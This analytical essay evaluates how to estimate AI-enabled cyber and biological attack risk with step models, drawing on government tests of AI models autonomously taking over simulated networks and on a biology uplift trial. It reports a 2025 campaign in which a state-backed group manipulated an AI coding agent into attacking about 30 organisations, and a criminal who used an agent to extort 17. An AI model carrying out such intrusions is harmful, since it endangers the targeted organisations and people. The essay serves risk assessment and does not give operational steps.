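Without clear experimental results, analysts have to judge how many steps to use. Murray and colleagues see several benefits in small steps. Experts can judge a narrow step without weighing many factors at once. Analysts can also see which steps limit attackers most, and so where better defences or more research would be most useful. AI benchmarks usually test narrow skills, which are easier to match to narrow steps.

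Splitting also loses information. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on many past intrusions, including methods that a list would leave out. If the analyst splits entry into specific actions, the estimate covers only those actions. Experts may also imagine different methods. One might estimate the first part of a step for a gang with a stolen password, while another estimates the second part for a gang exploiting a software flaw. Multiplying their estimates would then not give the probability of any possible attack.

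Murray and colleagues use five rules to decide when to stop:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover every way AI could help.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down different paths.
- Leave out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary.
- Leave out steps that can fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers.
- Don't split a step if choosing its parts would cause more error than letting experts consider all the routes together. This is usually the case when there are data on how often attackers achieve the step but not on how they do it.

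The rules about unnecessary and overlapping steps limit the bias that Yudkowsky describes. In the ransomware model, the team left out persistence, defence evasion and credential access. If it had included them at 80% each, the attack's estimated chance of success would have fallen from 6.4% to 3.3%, even though nothing about the gang or its victims had changed.

The rules don't solve the problem of routes nobody has thought of. Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term for these, the chance that an event happens in a way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If unlisted routes gave the ransom gang an independent 2% chance of success, the total would rise from 6.4% to 8.3%. The leak matters more when the listed steps multiply to a very small number. If those steps multiplied to 0.01%, a 1% leak would account for almost all the risk.

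### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

An analyst can look for these errors by having experts estimate the whole attack separately and then explaining any difference from the product:

1. Before showing experts the steps, ask how likely the whole attack is to succeed. Specify the same attacker, victim and definition of success as in the model.
2. Ask for the probability of each step, given success at all the earlier ones, and multiply.
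3. Work out how much each step would have to change to close the gap.
4. Look for a reason for the gap, then correct whichever estimate is wrong.

For the third task, an analyst can divide the direct estimate by the product of the step probabilities and take the nth root, where n is the number of steps. The SaferAI team assumed a 10% success rate when it estimated how many attacks a gang attempts, which can serve as a rough direct estimate. The probabilities of the nine steps multiply to 6.4%. The ninth root of 10 / 6.4 is about 1.05, so raising every probability by about 5%, such as lateral movement from 65% to 68%, would close the gap. A difference this small is well within the experts' uncertainty.

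If the direct estimate were 40%, the probability of each step would have to rise by about 23% to match it. Steps already at 85% or 90% can't rise that much, so small errors spread evenly over the steps couldn't explain the gap. The analyst could ask whether experts had pictured an average gang at the later steps, whether real gangs sometimes skip a step, and whether the easiest steps should be close to 100%. The person who answered 40% should also name the step most likely to fail and say how often it does. If they had been picturing a smooth, successful attack, they might then lower their estimate.

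The same check works within a step. If experts split lateral movement into three parts and gave each 80%, the product would be 51%, not the 65% they originally gave the whole step. To reach 65%, the parts would need to average about 87%. The experts would have to decide whether their estimates for the parts were too low or their original estimate was too high.

Gomez and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this kind of comparison. Participants could revise their direct forecasts after answering the more detailed questions. Those who revised them improved their average score by 0.05, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But 69% of participants changed nothing, and those who chose to revise may have had the most to correct. Organisers should therefore ask experts to explain a gap, because just giving them a chance to reconsider may have little effect.

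It is only mildly reassuring if the direct estimate agrees with the one calculated from the steps. Experts who remember their direct estimate may adjust the steps to match it, so it is better to have a different group make each estimate. Two groups can also reach similar totals for incompatible reasons, as Halstead and Righetti's respondents did when they attributed the danger from computer worms to different attackers.

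There have been too few attempted biological attacks to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. If experts can't explain a large gap between the two estimates, the analyst should publish both, since averaging them would hide the disagreement.

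## What tests and incidents covering whole attacks show

Analysts can also check a step model against attacks carried out from beginning to end. The UK's AI Security Institute lets AI models attack simulated networks, and AI did much of the work in a few known real campaigns. For biology, the nearest equivalent is a laboratory trial that covers part of one stage.

### The 32-step network

In six of ten tries, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a practice network called The Last Ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack runs from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network and would take a person about 20 hours. The model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. Anterola and colleagues took their measure of capability from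 a 2026 paper on this network by Folkerts and colleagues, but they warn that the measure isn't a direct estimate of how often real crimes succeed.

The six completions belong to a later version of the model. The first version, which the institute tested in April 2026, completed the attack three times in ten and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. GPT-5.5 finished two of its ten runs in the first results, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports, and three of ten in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

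Ten runs are too few to measure a completion rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 7% to 65% after three completions and 26% to 88% after six, so the true rates for the two versions of Mythos Preview could be closer than the observed ones. Using three completions in ten instead of six would lower Anterola and colleagues' estimate of added harm from $67.9 billion to about $59 billion a year. The extra completion for GPT-5.5 matters more, because it would raise the lower end of the interval above a 5% threshold.

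### Do runs stall at a few hard steps?

A model that completes all 32 steps in 30% of runs must pass each step with an average probability of about 96%, because 0.963³² is about 0.30. If the steps were independent and equally hard, and each run ended at its first failure, runs would average about 18 completed steps, and failed runs about 12. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18.

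The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest that the steps are not equally hard. If they were, a model that averages 16 steps would finish 22% of its runs and have about a 9% chance of finishing none in ten. Neither result is strong evidence alone, but both fit an attack whose early steps are fairly easy and whose later steps include a few that stop most runs.

Steps can differ in difficulty and still be independent. To test for dependence, an analyst would need to know whether runs that passed one hard step were more likely to pass the next. There is less reason to expect this here than among real gangs, because every run uses the same model against the same network. That design removes differences in attackers' skill and victims' defences, which are common causes of success at several steps and can make the product of the steps' average success rates far too low an estimate for the whole attack.

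The steps could still depend on one another through the token budget, because a run that spends most of its budget on an early step has less left for later ones. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens and expects that it would have gone further with more. Some runs that look stuck at a hard step may therefore have needed only more tokens, and a probability of completing that step means little unless the analyst also states the budget.

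It can also be hard to tell which step is the obstacle. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on a second practice network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the Cooling Tower attack in three of ten tries.

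### Single tasks as a guide to whole attacks

Step models usually take their evidence on AI from single tasks, and for GPT-5.5 two sets of single tasks give very different forecasts. The model completed the 32-step, 20-hour attack two or three times in ten. It passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as one of those tasks and allowed only one try, it would complete the attack about once in 50,000 runs. It also solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt once the testers lifted a tight limit on tokens. Each of those would take an expert at least eight hours, so a forecast based on them might make the 20-hour attack look almost certain to succeed.

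The first forecast is too low mainly because most of the steps are probably easier than expert-level tasks, and because a model can retry a step. The second is too high because a model in a network has to work out what to do next and remember what it has found, while a single task comes with a stated goal. Models also rank differently on single tasks than on whole attacks. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the expert-level tasks (71.4% against 68.6%) but completed the network attack less often, although there were so few runs that this could be chance.

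SaferAI's ransomware model comes surprisingly close. Four of its steps roughly cover the part of an attack that The Last Ones simulates: execution, privilege escalation, discovery and lateral movement. When AI saturates both of the model's benchmarks, their most likely values multiply to

0.60 × 0.82 × 0.81 × 0.71 = 0.28

The 28% is about the same as the rate at which the first version of Mythos Preview took over the simulated network. But the 28% is for a human gang using AI against real companies with some defences, while in the test the AI worked alone in a network without defenders. The gang's own skill would raise its chances and the defences would lower them, so the two figures could agree even if the estimates of both effects were badly wrong.

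### From never to always

The AI Security Institute's newest result is harder to reconcile with the 28%. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. The two Astra models took over the network in every completed run, and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do.

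A jump from never to always could come from one hard obstacle that only the newer models could pass, or from many small improvements. In a chain of 32 independent steps, raising the probability of passing each step from 93% to 99.7% raises the share of completed runs from 10% to about 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions, as the institute acknowledges.

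The models succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the lower end of the confidence interval for their success rate at 74%, but that interval applies only to this network. If the models could take over half of all networks every time and the other half never, 12 runs on one network from the first half would also all succeed. The institute would have to test many networks to estimate a success rate across companies, and it spent five months building this one.

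A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details but effectively started with a foothold, so the result is better evidence about the steps after entry than about entry itself. The next version will test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately, which would give an analyst two of the probabilities used in a step chain, that of getting in and that of succeeding afterwards.

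The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 200 yearly attempts in SaferAI's ransomware model would cost about $34,000, and a gang with $1 million could afford thousands. If criminals had a model like this without safeguards, working time would no longer limit the number of attempts much, and the number would depend on other factors, such as how many suitable victims they could find.

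### Networks that nobody defends

Neither network had a security team that watched for intruders and responded, though Zero Energy had automated controls. In The Last Ones, setting off alarms carried no penalty. A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it, so their absence could matter a lot. Suppose a security team had a 3% chance of spotting and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. A model that completed 60% of its runs without defenders would complete about 23% with them, since 0.97³² is about 0.38.

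The loss is smaller if defences vary between companies. If half the companies had no one watching and the other half had a 6% chance of stopping the intruder at each step, the average chance per step would still be 3%, but the model would succeed 34% of the time.

For the small companies in SaferAI's scenario, a network without a security team may be fairly realistic. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access. If the Astra models could take over nearly every such network, a gang that let one run should do about as well, and the 28% would be right only if defenders stopped about 72% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That is believable for a bank or a weapons manufacturer, but probably not for a company with 100 employees and no one on duty at night. The tests can't show how many attacks defenders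 would stop, because the models never had to avoid attention and may have chosen noisy methods when quieter ones would also have worked.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attacks face real defenders, but outsiders rarely learn how many attacks fail. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a partial exception, because the company could see how the attackers had used its model. A Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking organisations. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the intrusions succeeded.

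The 80% to 90% figure is AI's share of the work. Of the four factors in the risk equation, it most directly affects the number of attempts per attacker. If every operation had taken people the same amount of time, the group could have run five to ten times as many attacks with the same staff. But the work left to people may have been the slow part. If it had taken half of their hours before AI, handing the rest to AI would only have doubled the number of attacks.

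The campaign gives less information about the other factors:

- **Probability of success.** A subset of 30 could be one or 29, which is anything from 3% to 97%. Without a similar campaign by the same group before it had AI, even an exact count would not measure uplift.
- **Number of attackers.** The group was already in business, so the case doesn't show that AI draws in newcomers.
- **Harm per success.** Stolen secrets seldom come with a price.

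The case counts against one of SaferAI's results. In its model of state espionage, AI lowered the estimated risk, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder highly skilled attackers. The state-sponsored group in this case gave most of its tactical work to AI, so it evidently didn't find the tools much of a hindrance. But the group may have been less skilled than the top state unit in SaferAI's scenario, and its choice to use AI doesn't prove that the tools helped.

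An earlier case, from 2025, is more informative about newcomers. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a single month. The ransomware gang in SaferAI's model, with ten members and no AI, has about 13 successes in a year. This comparison makes AI look more useful than it is, because Anthropic publicised this criminal for being exceptional. The criminal also stole data without carrying out the full attack that SaferAI counts as a success. The AI scanned thousands of possible entry points to find the victims, so the success rate is 17 in 17 if only the extorted organisations count as attempts, or 17 in several thousand if every scan counts. SaferAI would not count the scans.

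### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Single campaigns can't show whether attacks are becoming more common, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations deal with attacks, sees many of them. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the rise to automated hacking tools, originally built to test defences, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

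A rise in incidents doesn't show by itself which factor has changed. The number of incidents an agency hears about is roughly

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × share reported

If that number doubles, any of the four could have doubled. The NCSC's statement points mainly to volume. The agency says the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and the tools offer no capability a typical attacker lacked, but AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Lower costs could mean more attackers, more attempts by each, or both.

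Speed can also raise the probability of success, even with old methods. Suppose companies repair a newly published flaw at a steady rate over 30 days. An attacker who needs 20 days to start exploiting it will find a third of companies still exposed, while one who needs five days will find five-sixths exposed. Persistence can also raise the probability of success. The NCSC's evidence therefore points to a higher volume of attacks but does not rule out a higher success rate.

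If much of the rise comes from existing attackers trying more often, SaferAI's simulated experts were too cautious. They estimated that even an AI that saturated both benchmarks would increase the ransomware gang's attempts by only a quarter. The agency's description of the rise is too vague to check that estimate, since "marked" could mean 20% or 200%, and the agency may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

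Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, software companies were already fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The later statement dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Organisations take time to notice and report intrusions, so a few weeks without a reported rise in attacks are poor evidence that a new capability has done no harm. The increase in repairs also matters for any longer forecast, because each repair removes a way in for attackers once users install it. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

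### A laboratory trial with novices

Nobody can count biological attacks in this way, but researchers can measure whether AI helps people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of this kind, run by the research organisation Active Site. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Three of the tasks form a core sequence that uses harmless materials to model part of the work of producing a virus.

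AI seemed to help a little on single tasks. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people with AI than without it reached 21 of them.

AI's advantage disappeared over the whole core sequence. Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Among those who succeeded at growing cells, 7.5% of the 53 with AI also completed the other two tasks, compared with 12% of the 42 without it. This would be expected if AI helped weaker participants past the first task and they then failed at the others, but with only nine complete successes, it could easily be chance. The range for AI's effect on the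 whole sequence runs from cutting success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial can't rule out a doubling.

The researchers had built their own small step model to decide how many people to recruit. They estimated a probability for each core task and assumed a moderate correlation between two of the tasks. The table compares their forecast with the product of the same probabilities, with a survey of specialists and superforecasters, and with the outcome.

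| Chance of completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' step model, with correlation | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| The same probabilities, multiplied as if independent | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In this trial, both the step-based estimates and the survey estimate were too high, whereas critics of multiplying step probabilities expect the results to be too low. Allowing for correlation, though correct in principle, moved the forecast further from the result because the task probabilities were too high. The researchers had assumed a 53% success rate for growing cells without AI, close to the actual 55%, so most of the error came from the other two tasks, which proved much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. The trial shows that a few badly judged steps can matter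 more than how an analyst combines them, though one trial can't show that step models usually overestimate.

Uplift didn't compound from task to task either. From the pooled results, the researchers estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Compounded over three tasks, that would be a factor of 2.9. But they estimate a factor of only 1.32 for the core sequence, using a statistical model that allows for differences in participants' skill. Some of the gap arises because the 1.42 is for a hypothetical new task. Another likely reason is that the people who complete a whole sequence tend to be those who needed the least help.

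AI helped much more when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of eight sets of test problems, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. In a laboratory, though, a person has to do the physical work, and participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An analyst who applied the uplift from the computer-based tests to production would probably have overestimated how much mid-2025 AI helped.

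The trial's "whole sequence" covers only laboratory work, leaving out acquisition and release. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. For a model like Righetti's, the trial can inform only the share of people who could do the laboratory work. Righetti, also one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed in his AI scenario that this share rises elevenfold among science and engineering graduates. The trial makes an effect that large unlikely for novices using mid-2025 AI, but its participants were mostly undergraduates, and the models they used are now more than a year old.
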